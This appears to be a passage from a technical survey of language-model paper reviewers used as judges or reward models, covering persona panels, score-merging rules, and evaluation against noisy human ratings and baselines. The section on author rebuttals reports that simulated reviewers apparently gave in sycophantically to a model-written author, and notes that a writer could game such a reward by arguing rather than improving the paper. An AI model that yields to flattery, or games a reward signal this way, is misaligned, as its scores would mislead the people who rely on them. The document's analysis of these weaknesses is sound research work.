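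Averaging also does not remove a constant bias. Suppose a judge rates papers 1 point too high on average and its errors have a variance of 1.5. Its expected squared error is $1^2+1.5=2.5$. Averaging four reviewers with uncorrelated errors would reduce it to 1.375, but no number of reviewers could reduce it below 1.

A bias that is the same for every draft does little harm in training or selection, because it doesn't change which draft scores highest. Bias towards something the writer can control, such as confident prose, is much more harmful, and adding reviewers only makes the panel reward it more consistently.

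### Do personas make different mistakes?

Personas are meant to lower the correlation by making the reviewers differ. Bougie and Watanabe (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Reviews*, modelled theirs on real reviewers. Their system, Generative Agent Reviewers, assigns each paper three to six personas and a meta-reviewer, all running on GPT-4o-mini in the main experiments. Each persona has traits such as strictness, expertise, open-mindedness and attention to technical detail.

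A language model measures a human reviewer's strictness by comparing their review with randomly chosen reviews of other papers. The strictness score is the share of comparisons in which the model rates that person's review as stricter. Because a harsh review may simply mean a weak paper, the model also receives the other reviews of the same paper.

The personas then review a condensed version of the paper, a graph that links its ideas and claims to the supporting results. They revise their reviews over several rounds, using human comments on similar work.

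On 1,000 ICLR 2023 papers, personas based on real reviewers reached a balanced accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.64 for random personas. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on accepted and rejected papers.) Part of this gap may come from leaked information. Reviewers are anonymous, so Bougie and Watanabe could profile each one from only a single review, presumably of the paper being tested. A strict profile would then be a clue that the paper was rejected, even with the correction for weak papers. A newly generated draft has no human reviewers to copy, so the result for random personas better indicates how such a panel would perform as a reward model.

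A small neural network that selected the personas did better still, at 0.74. But Bougie and Watanabe describe its training goal as maximising the acceptance rate, which would be a bad goal for a reward model.

Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewerToo*, used a larger cast on 1,963 ICLR 2025 submissions, with gpt-oss-120b behind every persona. A theorist looks for formal rigour, an empiricist for sound experiments and a pedagogical reviewer for clear writing. Others are critical or permissive by instruction. They reached these accept/reject accuracies:

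| Verdict from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Theorist | 71.9% |
| Pedagogical reviewer | 70.3% |
| Empiricist | 67.6% |
| Critical reviewer | 53.6% |
| Permissive reviewer | 46.8% |
| Majority vote of the first three | 71.2% |
| Majority vote of all personas | 75.1% |
| Average of all personas | 64.8% |
| Written meta-review of the first three | 74.8% |
| Written meta-review of all personas | 81.8% |

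Rejecting everything would have scored about 55%.

A majority vote of the best three personas was right 71.2% of the time, less often than the theorist alone. If their errors were independent, the vote would have been right about 78% of the time. So the three personas mostly went wrong on the same papers, despite instructions to care about different things.

Sahu and colleagues also measured agreement between verdicts with Cohen's kappa, where 0 again means chance level. The reviewer with no special persona agreed with the majority vote at a kappa of about 0.5, though that vote includes its own verdict. Kappa between simulated and human reviewers was only 0.1 to 0.2. A bias shared by the simulated reviewers could produce this pattern, but kappa also rises when reviewers agree because they are all correct.

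The critical and permissive reviewers barely agreed with the others, sometimes less than expected by chance. This disagreement doesn't make them useful, because a reviewer who rejects nearly everything will disagree with the rest of the panel without knowing anything they don't. *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System* (2026) goes further and includes a "bluffer", who is confident after reading only part of the paper, and a "skimmer", who barely engages with it. Such personas make sense in a simulation of a real conference, but in a reward model they would mostly add noise.

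There is less evidence on how closely reviewers agree within a single DeepReviewer or CycleReviewer output. In the example that Zhu and colleagues use to illustrate DeepReviewer, all four simulated reviewers give the paper a 6, while its human reviewers gave it three 6s and an 8, but a single example is weak evidence. Training on machine-written reviews probably makes simulated reviewers even less varied, since it made reviews of the same paper more alike in the experiments by Ho and colleagues.

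A developer can estimate the correlation directly by having the judge review a few hundred papers twice in separate runs, subtracting the human mean from both scores, and correlating the two sets of differences. The estimate will be somewhat too high, because noise in the human mean enters both differences. If it is still far below 0.7, a larger panel is worth paying for. If it is higher, the money is better spent on using a different base model for some of the reviewers, which neither persona study tried within a single panel.

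### Letting an author argue back

An author might correct a mistake that the reviewers share and so won't correct in one another. In ReviewerToo, another model plays the author. It reads all the reviews and writes a rebuttal, and each reviewer may then respond once.

This made the verdicts worse. The theorist's F1 score on accept/reject decisions fell from 71.9 to 63.6, and the pedagogical reviewer's from 68.2 to 63.0. Before the rebuttal, the theorist accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and rejected 68% of those it had turned down. Afterwards, it accepted 88% of the good papers but rejected only 45% of the bad ones. (The paper prints these numbers as error rates, but they fit its accuracy figures only if they are rates of correct verdicts.)

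Sahu and colleagues suspect that the reviewers are sycophantic and give in to an author they believe is human. A writer could easily exploit a reward model with this weakness, getting a higher score by arguing well instead of fixing the paper.

AgentReview is a broader simulation, with models acting as reviewers, authors and area chairs. Zhu and colleagues compared it with AI Scientist's reviewing method, running both on the same three commercial and open models with papers from two years of ICLR. AgentReview's ratings had a lower squared error in all six comparisons, but it ranked the papers better in only three, worse in two and equally well in one. With DeepSeek-V3 on ICLR 2024, its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.35, compared with 0.23 for AI Scientist. With Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on ICLR 2025, it was 0.10, compared with 0.26. The two systems also use different prompts, so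 the discussion may not explain these differences.

Arguing about individual criticisms looks more promising than arguing about the verdict, because a criticism can be checked against the paper more directly than a score can. An author can refute a complaint about a missing baseline, for example, by pointing to the table that includes it. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called DIAGPaper that takes this approach. Its reviewers list weaknesses under set criteria, a rebuttal step tests whether each weakness is valid, and a last step ranks the remaining ones by severity.

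### Merging the scores

Take the judge from the first section that notices a paper's overlapping test data in 30% of its critiques and gives a 3, and otherwise gives a 6. Suppose it writes four independent reviews. The chance that at least one of them catches the overlap is $1-0.7^4$, or 76%, so the panel is far better than a single review at finding the flaw. The merging rule determines what happens next. In the most common case, exactly one reviewer catches it:

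| Rule | Result for scores of 3, 6, 6 and 6 | What the rule loses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.25 | Dilutes a fatal flaw to a fraction of a point |
| Median | 6 | Ignores a single low score altogether |
| Majority vote | Accept, 3 to 1 | Ignores a single low score and how low it was |
| Lowest score | 3 | Lets one false alarm sink a good paper |
| Written meta-review | Depends on the meta-reviewer | May drop the flaw as one person's opinion |

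A majority vote can be worse than a single review because it strengthens whatever the judge does most often. Here the judge usually misses the overlap. The chance that at least three of the four reviewers catch it is only 8%, so the vote rejects this paper far less often than a single review would.

The rules also give a writer in training different incentives. If the writer removes the overlap, all four scores become 6. The mean goes up by 0.75, but the median and the vote don't change, so only the mean rewards the writer for the repair. With an odd number of reviewers, the median can only be one of the six values that ICLR allowed, which brings back the tied scores that hurt pointwise judges. But the median protects the result from one careless reviewer, which the mean doesn't.

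Taking the lowest score, which CycleReviewer puts first, would keep the flaw reflected in the merged verdict, but it would do the same for false alarms. If each of four independent reviewers had a 10% chance of alleging a fatal flaw in a sound paper, 34% of sound papers would get at least one false alarm.

Tests of these rules on real papers give mixed results. In ReviewerToo, the average scored 64.8%, well below the majority vote's 75.1%. This may be because of the critical and permissive personas, whose extreme recommendations can shift an average a lot but each count as only one vote. If so, averaging would do less harm in a panel without such personas, like CycleReviewer's.

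Bougie and Watanabe compared a written meta-review with a simple rule that accepts a paper if its scores reach a threshold of 6. With GPT-4o-mini, the rule did better on all three of their datasets (for example, 0.70 against 0.66 in balanced accuracy on ICLR 2023), and it also did better with three open models. With GPT-4o, the meta-review did better on all three datasets (0.74 against 0.72 on ICLR 2023). Weighing conflicting reviews may therefore need a stronger model than writing them does. The differences are about as large as the reported uncertainty, but their direction was consistent across datasets for both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

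ReviewerToo has the strongest result for a written meta-review, with 81.8% accuracy against 75.1% for the vote. Besides merging the reviews, its meta-reviewer checks their claims against the paper and a summary of related work, discards the ones it can't support, and weights the rest by importance. Some of the gain probably comes from this extra look at the paper rather than from merging.

The result also depends on which reviews are merged. When Sahu and colleagues added their "base" reviewing to the three best personas, the meta-review's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 61.2%. The test papers were also easier to judge than a normal batch. They included every oral and spotlight paper, ICLR's two highest grades of acceptance, but only 300 of the 3,115 ordinary acceptances, which are the papers most likely to be near the threshold.

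Checking each claim against the paper is still the best way to protect a lone reviewer who is right, because whether a table contradicts the abstract doesn't depend on how many reviewers noticed. But the check can also fail in this case. Sahu and colleagues added it partly to keep unusually negative reviewers from swaying the meta-reviewer, and a reviewer who has found something everyone else missed looks just like an unusually negative one. If the evidence is in the appendix and the check covers only the abstract, it will discard the most important comment in the set.

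A sensible design for a reward model is to use the mean rating as the basic score and handle alleged fatal flaws separately. When any reviewer reports such a flaw, a second model checks the relevant passages. If it confirms the flaw, the system caps the score below the acceptance threshold. None of these studies tests this combination. The invented paper with ratings of 5, 6 and 8 would score below the threshold if the second model confirmed the flaw in the appendix, even though its mean rating is 6.3.

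## Measuring a judge when human reviewers disagree

A developer choosing between merging rules or between judges needs a standard to compare their scores with. For a paper, the best available standard is the ratings of three or four human reviewers, and a different three or four might have reached the opposite decision.

### Two committees for one paper

To measure how often committees disagree about the same paper, the NeurIPS organisers copied a random 10% of submissions in 2021 and gave the two copies to separate committees of reviewers and chairs, who didn't know about the experiment. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the outcomes for 882 papers in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. Both committees accepted 99 papers, neither accepted 580, and they split on the remaining 203, or 23%. Committees that decided at random with the same acceptance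 rate would have split on 35%. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. In a 2014 NeurIPS experiment, the committees split on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%.

The organisers showed some of the chairs the other committee's reviews and asked what had happened. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline. In 45%, the chair stood by the original decision, and in only 7% the chair preferred the other committee's. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or close earlier work that the other had missed. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, conclude in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the inconsistency comes from the subjectivity of reviewers' assessments. More careful reviewing would catch the incorrect proofs, but reviewers would still value different things.

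ICLR has not run such an experiment, but *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) uses its public ratings to estimate that two four-person committees would have disagreed on 24% of the papers it decided in 2024. This estimate is probably too low, because the same method gave 22% when applied to ICLR 2021 ratings at NeurIPS's acceptance rate, while the real NeurIPS committees disagreed on 27% of the papers that authors hadn't withdrawn.

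A paper's "true score" can only mean something like the average rating that a very large number of suitable reviewers would give it. Any prejudice those reviewers share is therefore part of the true score.

### The measures and what they hide

Researchers use seven measures to compare judges, most of them with the mean human rating as the target:

| Measure | Definition | What a good result can hide |
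|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | Average distance between the judge's score and the human mean | A judge that gives every paper a middling score |
| Mean squared error | Average of the squared distance, so large misses count most | The same |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the judge's ordering of papers and the human one, from −1 to 1 | Scores that are all too high or too low |
| Pairwise accuracy | Share of pairs in which the judge prefers the paper that people rated higher | The same, and how the test counts ties |
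| Decision accuracy | Share of accept/reject decisions that match the conference's | A judge that nearly always gives the commoner decision |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall for one decision, or the average over both (macro F1) | Whether the mistakes are borderline papers or obvious ones |
| Repeatability | Share of repeated judgements with the same verdict | Whether the verdict is right |

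Error and correlation can give opposite impressions of the same judge. For the ICLR 2026 papers in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), human ratings averaged 4.3 and a GPT model's averaged 6.8. This 2.5-point gap adds 6.25 to the model's squared error but has no effect on its rank correlation.

Pairwise accuracy and rank correlation measure nearly the same thing. Without ties, pairwise accuracy is $(1+\tau)/2$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's rank correlation. DeepReviewer (Zhu et al.) has a pairwise accuracy of 62% on ICLR 2024 papers, which looks less impressive when converted to a $\tau$ of about 0.24.

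Decision accuracy is the easiest measure to misread. The two NeurIPS committees agreed on 77.0% of papers, but a rule that rejected every paper would have agreed with a committee on 77.3%. F1 for acceptances shows the difference, since it is 0 for that rule and 0.49 when one committee's acceptances are used to predict the other's.

The same check also applies to prompted models. In tests by Weng and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini had a decision accuracy of 53.1% and a macro F1 of 34.7. A judge that reached 53.1% by giving every paper the same verdict would also have a macro F1 of 34.7, so GPT-4o-mini was evidently either accepting almost every paper or rejecting almost every paper.

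Decision accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, even though *Learning What Evaluators Value* found that a single reviewer could change many of the ICLR 2026 decisions. The measure unfairly favors human reviewers, because their own ratings helped produce the decisions.

A judge's correlation with reviewers' scores has a ceiling below 1 because reviewers disagree. The mean scores of the two NeurIPS committees had a correlation of 0.586. If the committees' errors were independent, a judge that knew every paper's true score would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.586}$, or 0.77, with either committee's mean. A judge that reaches 0.4 would therefore be about halfway to that ceiling.

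### Comparing a judge with one reviewer

Weng and colleagues wanted to know whether CycleReviewer's scores were closer to the truth than an individual reviewer's. They set one reviewer aside and used the other reviewers' ratings as a stand-in, or proxy, for the true score. With ratings $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and reviewer 1 set aside, the proxy squared error is

$$\left(y_1-\bar y'\right)^2,\qquad \bar y'=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}y_i.$$

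For a judge, its score takes the place of $y_1$.

This is the formula in the paper's appendix. The main text prints the target as the maximum of the other ratings, although the same paragraph describes it in words as their average. The maximum looks like a misprint, and the results support that reading. Ratings of the same ICLR 2024 paper have a variance of about 2. With four reviewers and normally distributed errors, comparing one rating with the average of the others should give a squared error of about 2.7, and comparing it with their maximum should give more than 4.5. Weng and colleagues report 2.34 for individual reviewers and 1.43 for CycleReviewer. (They describe this as a 48.77% reduction, but the two printed errors give 39%.)

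### What the noise does to the comparison

Suppose each rating is the paper's true score plus an independent error with variance $s^2$. The average of $n-1$ ratings then has an error variance of $s^2/(n-1)$. An individual reviewer's expected proxy error includes the reviewer's own noise and the target's:

$$s^2+\frac{s^2}{n-1}=s^2\left(1+\frac{1}{n-1}\right).$$

A perfect judge has no noise of its own, but the target still does, so its expected error is $s^2/(n-1)$ rather than zero.

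With four reviewers, an error of 2.34 implies that $s^2 = 2.34 \times \tfrac{3}{4} = 1.755$, and the floor on a perfect judge's error is 0.585. CycleReviewer's error of 1.43 is 0.845 above the floor, so it is typically about 0.9 points from the true score, compared with 1.3 for a reviewer. But the training and test data average only about 3.2 reviews per paper. With three reviewers, $s^2$ is 1.56, the floor is 0.78, and CycleReviewer is 0.65 above it.

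The independence assumption is doubtful because discussion had already brought the public ratings closer together. With four reviewers and a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, the same 2.34 would imply a variance of 2.19 and a floor of 1.02. Discussion therefore makes the human reviewers look better in this test than they are.

On these figures, CycleReviewer's scores are closer to the truth than one person's. But so are those of a much simpler judge.

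### A judge that never reads the paper

Take a judge that gives every paper the same score, the average rating of all papers. Let $v$ be the variance of true scores between papers. The constant judge's expected proxy error is

$$v+\frac{s^2}{n-1},$$

which is lower than the individual reviewer's whenever $v < s^2$, that is, whenever papers differ from one another by less than reviewers of the same paper do.

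ICLR's first-round ratings in 2024 varied more within papers than between them. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* reports that among confident reviewers, the variance was 2.23 within papers and 0.70 between them. Among less confident reviewers, it was 1.96 within papers and 0.39 between them.

The public ratings imply a wider spread between papers. *Paper Quality Assessment based on Individual Wisdom Metrics from Open Peer Review* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.361 between two reviewers of the same ICLR 2023 paper. In the noise model this correlation equals $v/(v+s^2)$, so $v$ is 0.56 times $s^2$. Huang attributes 41% of the variance in final ICLR 2024 ratings to the paper, which makes $v$ 0.69 times $s^2$. Huang's estimate is on a statistical scale underlying the ratings, so it converts only approximately to rating points.

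The table adds each estimate of $v$ to the floor calculated from Weng and colleagues' data:

| Judge | Proxy squared error, 4 reviewers | 3 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual reviewer (reported) | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| CycleReviewer (reported) | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Constant, spread from less confident reviewers, 2024 | 0.98 | 1.17 |
| Constant, spread from confident reviewers, 2024 | 1.29 | 1.48 |
| Constant, spread from the 2023 correlation | 1.58 | 1.66 |
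| Constant, spread from Huang's 2024 estimate | 1.80 | 1.86 |
| Perfect judge | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The constant, which gives every paper the same score, has lower error than the individual reviewer in every row. Having lower error than a single reviewer is therefore no evidence that a judge can tell a good paper from a bad one.

Whether CycleReviewer beats the constant is less certain. Its test used public ratings, so the last two estimates of the spread are the most relevant, and by those it does somewhat better. Calculating the variance of the papers' mean ratings in the test set would settle the question, because that variance is the constant's squared error against the mean of all reviewers.

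Reviewers' ratings are informative, even though the constant does well on squared error. With a correlation of 0.361 between reviewers, one reviewer's rating has a correlation of $\sqrt{0.361}$, or 0.60, with the true score, while the constant can't rank papers at all. Squared error penalises the noise in reviewers' ratings, and the constant has no noise. Squared error also favours any judge that averages several simulated ratings over a person who has to choose one of six numbers.

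### Current models against simple baselines

The same problem affects tests of newer models. *Style over Substance?* (2026) held out one human reviewer for each of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, then compared the ratings from that reviewer and three models with the other reviewers' mean rating. Its alignment score is 1 minus the absolute difference from that mean, with ratings rescaled to a 0–1 range. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882 and the held-out reviewers scored 0.835.

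Giving every paper the same score would probably have done at least as well as Claude. The human figure corresponds to an average gap of 1.65 points, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* reports a standard deviation of 1.9 for individual ICLR 2026 ratings. Under the noise model, with four reviewers and normal errors, a constant score has an alignment of about 0.90. This is a rough estimate, since the 1.65 and 1.9 come from different samples of papers.

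The study's acceptance test is more convincing because it includes a baseline of this kind, a fixed probability of acceptance. All three models predicted decisions better than that baseline. Claude gave an accepted paper a higher score than a rejected one 71% of the time.

In *Beyond Rating*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and reviewing systems on 1,000 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. They report the number of reviews with each rating, which is enough to calculate a baseline. A judge that always answered 6 would miss the individual ratings by 0.97 points on average, and the papers' mean ratings by at most about 0.97. None of the nine general-purpose models did better. DeepSeek-V3.2 and the largest Qwen3 model missed by 0.98, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 1.14.

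Only DeepReviewer (0.85) and OpenReviewer (0.86) beat the constant, and both were trained on papers from some of the same conferences and years. The constant does especially well here because Li and colleagues removed papers whose reviewers disagreed strongly, so the remaining ratings cluster around 6.

Unlike a constant score, a baseline that reads only the title and abstract can correlate with human ratings. In *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025), a small model of this kind had a correlation of 0.33 with mean ICLR 2024 ratings, compared with 0.16 for AI Scientist's prompted reviewer and 0.41 for human reviewers. A judge could therefore reach a correlation of 0.33 from topic and phrasing, without assessing the experiments.

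### What the score leaves out of the critique

All these measures would give the same result if someone deleted every critique and kept the scores. Li and colleagues designed their benchmark to assess the text as well. A language model splits each review into separate points and decides which of the judge's points match a human reviewer's. Precision is the share of the judge's points that match a point from any reviewer. For recall they use

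$$\max_k\ \frac{\text{points by reviewer } k \text{ that the judge also made}}{\text{all points by reviewer } k}.$$

Suppose the judge made three of one reviewer's four points and one of another's five. Its recall is 0.75, the higher of its scores against the two reviewers. Pooling their points would give 4/9, or 0.44. Taking the maximum means the judge doesn't have to agree with every reviewer.

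Other measures cover how well the summary reflects the paper, how the points divide among topics such as novelty and experiments, whether the questions are well founded, and how formulaic the writing is. Several models outscore the human reviewers on the summary measure because long summaries full of the paper's own terms get higher scores.

Accurate ratings and informative critiques often came from different models:

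| Judge | Rating error | Recall of weaknesses | Precision of weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenReviewer (8B) | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.03 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.14 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.14 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

Li and colleagues nevertheless argue that a judge must find the same weaknesses as human reviewers before it can score reliably. Their main evidence is a correlation of −0.78 between recall of weaknesses and rating error across the general-purpose models. Most of that correlation comes from two Llama models, which did worst on both measures. For the other seven, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.27. OpenReviewer is also hard to reconcile with the argument, because it has nearly the lowest error but one of the lowest recalls.

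A judge can still raise its recall by listing more complaints, which may partly explain why GPT-5.2 has high recall and low precision. In *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, Parsa and Rezaei (2026) had a model write 512 distinct criticisms of each of ten papers, which covered 79% of the issues in the human reviews. That list is too long for an author to read, but when they had models pick the best 32 criticisms from a pool of 256, coverage fell from 74% to between 35% and 39%.

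Recall also doesn't count correct criticisms that no reviewer made. For example, one generated criticism pointed out that a benchmark had used different methods to extract answers from reasoning models and from other models, which might have distorted the comparison.

The choice of matching model can also affect the results. Li and colleagues got almost the same results when they replaced Qwen with DeepSeek. But when Parsa and Rezaei had two models check the same 45,568 pairs of points at the same threshold, one found 660 matches and the other found 8.

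Testing a judge on planted errors requires no human reviews, because the tester knows what the judge should find. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) mapped how the claims and evidence in 257 published papers depend on one another, then rewrote passages to contradict the rest of the paper. This produced 1,164 altered papers, with contradictions involving anything from a main claim to a minor detail. A language model checked whether any of a system's four reviews pointed out the contradiction.

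Teo and colleagues' reviewing system caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times as many as the next-best system. AI Scientist's reviewer, one of the other systems tested, correlated with human ratings almost as well on a separate set of ICLR 2025 papers (0.54 compared with 0.59). Two judges can thus match human ratings about equally well but differ greatly in how often they detect that a paper contradicts itself. Part of the difference comes from the underlying models, since one of the other systems improved considerably when it used the same Claude model as Teo and colleagues' system.

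Planted errors are probably easier to find than real ones. When authors had withdrawn a paper because of a mistake, the best system found the mistake in 16% to 26% of cases, depending on how closely its comment had to match the authors' explanation.

### A test protocol

A developer with a few hundred papers and their reviews can avoid most of these traps:

1. Hold out later papers, with their submitted versions and first-round ratings where possible. Keep the papers on which reviewers disagreed, because a working judge will meet them too.
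2. Run three baselines on the same papers: the training set's mean rating, its commoner decision, and a small model that sees only the paper's length and how often each word occurs. If the judge can't beat the third, nothing in its scores shows that it has followed the argument.
3. For a human comparison, set aside one reviewer at a time and compare that reviewer and the judge with the same remaining ratings. If the judge's score averages four simulated reviews, also set aside two reviewers and use their mean.
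4. Report squared error and rank correlation together, separately for each conference and year, with the baselines in the same table. With 100 papers, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.1. In Teo and colleagues' tests, on about 100 papers per conference, one system's rank correlation was 0.46 for NeurIPS and −0.01 for ICLR.
5. Judge each paper at least five times with the settings planned for real use. Report how often two runs give the same verdict, and give human agreement both for single runs and for the average. Repeatability means little alone, since the constant judge has a perfect record.
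6. Plant contradictions in copies of some test papers and judge both versions. Check whether the critique identifies the contradiction and whether the score falls, because a writer trained on the score will learn nothing from a flaw that appears only in the critique.

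## How trained judges compare with closed-source models

Judges trained on ICLR reviews give scores much closer to human reviewers' scores than prompted closed-source models do, but most of that advantage comes from learning how ICLR reviewers use the rating scale. The trained judges were only slightly better at ranking papers in 2025, and current closed-source models do about as well. Repeatability is harder to compare because no one seems to have published repeat runs of CycleReviewer or DeepReviewer.

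### CycleReviewer and the models of 2024

Weng and colleagues compared CycleReviewer with six prompted models, most of them closed-source, on their ICLR 2024 test papers. The prompted models followed the reviewing method of AI Scientist, which includes a worked example, a round of self-criticism and the merging of several reviews. The two error columns use the other reviewers' mean rating as the target:

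| Judge | Squared error | Absolute error | Decision accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reviewer | 2.34 | 1.16 | 75.4% | 75.4 |
| CycleReviewer (123B) | 1.43 | 0.92 | 74.2% | 74.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.02 | 1.34 | 51.0% | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.44 | 1.53 | 53.1% | 34.7 |
| GLM-4 | 4.45 | 1.81 | 49.5% | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 4.62 | 1.83 | 45.1% | 40.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.40 | 2.23 | 48.1% | 32.4 |
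| GPT-4o | 6.61 | 2.24 | 52.6% | 34.5 |

Weng and colleagues report a 26.89% reduction in absolute error relative to an individual reviewer, but the errors in their table give 21%. Their reported reduction in squared error doesn't match the table either. Both reductions would be correct if the individual reviewer's errors were about 2.79 (squared) and 1.26 (absolute), so they may come from an earlier version of the table.

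CycleReviewer's squared error is less than half that of the best prompted model. But poor judgement can't fully explain the prompted models' results, because all six have a larger squared error than a judge that gives every paper the average score. By the previous section's estimates, that judge would get 1.86 at most. GPT-4o also did far worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's two errors are about what a judge would get by giving every paper the same score, if that score were roughly 2.2 points away from the human average.

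The decisions fit this explanation. The macro F1 scores of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GLM-4 and GPT-4o-mini are almost exactly what a judge would get by giving every paper the same verdict. With this prompt, the models' decisions were evidently not calibrated to ICLR's acceptance threshold. The models may still have ranked the papers sensibly, but we can't tell from the table because Weng and colleagues report no rank correlations.

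CycleReviewer's 74.2% is a strong result on this test set. Judges that gave every paper the same verdict scored around 50%, so about half of the papers must have been accepted. Individual reviewers scored only slightly higher than CycleReviewer, even though their ratings had helped decide which papers were accepted.

### DeepReviewer and the models of 2025

Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison a year later with DeepReviewer, smaller versions of CycleReviewer and newer prompted models, again using AI Scientist's method. They did report rank correlations. In the table, each cell gives the result for ICLR 2024 papers and then for ICLR 2025 papers, and the last row is a rule that rejects everything:

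| Judge | Squared error | Rank correlation | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepReviewer (14B) | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.36 / 0.40 | 64.1% / 68.8% |
| CycleReviewer (70B) | 2.49 / 2.43 | 0.34 / 0.27 | 63.0% / 67.8% |
| CycleReviewer (8B) | 2.89 / 2.45 | 0.28 / 0.28 | 63.5% / 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.16 / 4.77 | 0.33 / 0.32 | 52.5% / 42.6% |
| o1 | 4.34 / 4.31 | 0.26 / 0.30 | 45.0% / 41.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.44 / 3.10 | 0.04 / −0.02 | 47.9% / 55.8% |
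| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 4.93 / 3.92 | 0.07 / 0.26 | 57.4% / 61.4% |
| Reject every paper | – | – | 56.3% / 68.9% |

The last row shows the accuracy of a rule that rejects every paper, calculated from the test sets' acceptance rates of 43.7% for 2024 and 31.1% for 2025. DeepReviewer beats this rule by 8 points on the 2024 papers, but its 68.78% on the 2025 papers is a tenth of a point below the rule. DeepReviewer does accept some of the 2025 papers, since its F1 score is 0.62 and the rule's macro F1 would be 0.41. Still, anyone citing the 69% as a success should also cite the rule's score.

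CycleReviewer's accuracy on ICLR 2024 is also about 11 points lower here than in its own paper. The versions tested here are smaller, and this test set has fewer accepted papers. But CycleReviewer had probably trained on many of the test papers, because both groups drew on a large share of that year's submissions and Zhu and colleagues chose their test papers at random.

The comparison with prompted models uses fewer papers than the full test sets, which have 652 and 634. The percentages that Zhu and colleagues report for most of the prompted models correspond to whole numbers of papers out of about 100, and for o1 on ICLR 2025 out of 48. A rank correlation from 48 papers has a standard error of about 0.15. DeepReviewer's lead over DeepSeek-R1, of 0.03 in one year and 0.08 in the other, could easily be due to chance.

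### Calibration or ranking?

The squared errors in that table differ by a factor of three, while several of the rank correlations are close together. A short calculation shows how both can be true. Let $j$ be a judge's score, $h$ the mean human rating, $\sigma_h^2$ the variance of $h$ across papers and $r$ the correlation between $j$ and $h$. Suppose a developer may shift and stretch the judge's scores to fit the conference's scale as well as possible. The remaining squared error is

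$$\min_{a,b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[(a+bj-h)^2\big]=(1-r^2)\,\sigma_h^2 .$$

After this adjustment, the remaining error depends only on the correlation. It is 87% of the variance in human ratings for DeepReviewer, whose correlation is 0.36, and 89% for DeepSeek-R1, whose correlation is 0.33. The next table gives DeepReviewer's advantage before and after the adjustment, for 2024 and then 2025. The last column is approximate because it was calculated by treating the reported rank correlations as ordinary ones.

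| DeepReviewer compared with | Reduction in squared error as printed | Reduction after ideal rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% / 72% | 2% / 7% |
| o1 | 70% / 69% | 6% / 8% |
| CycleReviewer (70B) | 47% / 45% | 2% / 10% |

Nearly all of the advantage in squared error therefore comes from calibration to the venue's scale. Part of this is a difference in average score. In another of Zhu and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 gave papers an average of 6.68 and DeepReviewer 5.38, while the human average was 5.33. DeepSeek-R1's higher average alone would add about 1.8 to its squared error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 5.55, close to the human average, but its scores were almost unrelated to the human ratings, so rescaling could not fix them.

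A developer can also get calibration without training a judge. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which adding guidance for area chairs to the prompt cut the average gap between model and human scores from 1.46 points to 0.20. The rank correlation barely changed, rising from 0.377 to 0.387. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026), a study of 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions, likewise treats matching the average human score and ranking papers in the same order as humans as claims that need separate evidence.

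Moving the accept threshold can help as much as changing the prompt. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini score 230 papers from their abstracts. When they counted every score of 6 or more as an acceptance, the model's agreement with the real decisions was almost nil (Cohen's kappa of 0.05). When they kept the same scores but set the threshold to reject about the right share of papers, kappa rose to 0.29.

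A fair comparison would give the closed-source model some rated papers to calibrate on. Calibration matters less if the judge is used only to choose between drafts.

### Newer closed-source models

Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, tested three recent models on ICLR 2026 papers. They took 100 rejected papers, 100 posters (ordinary acceptances) and 100 orals, matched by topic, and removed any sign of the decision. Each model wrote one review per paper from the same instructions, and the 900 reviews cost about \$300. The median ratings were:

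| | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (mean per paper) | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude scored papers on roughly the same scale as human reviewers without any training on reviews, but Gemini's scores were about two points too high. All three models separated accepted papers from rejected ones, but unlike human reviewers, none rated orals significantly higher than posters. None of the models gave a 0 or a 10.

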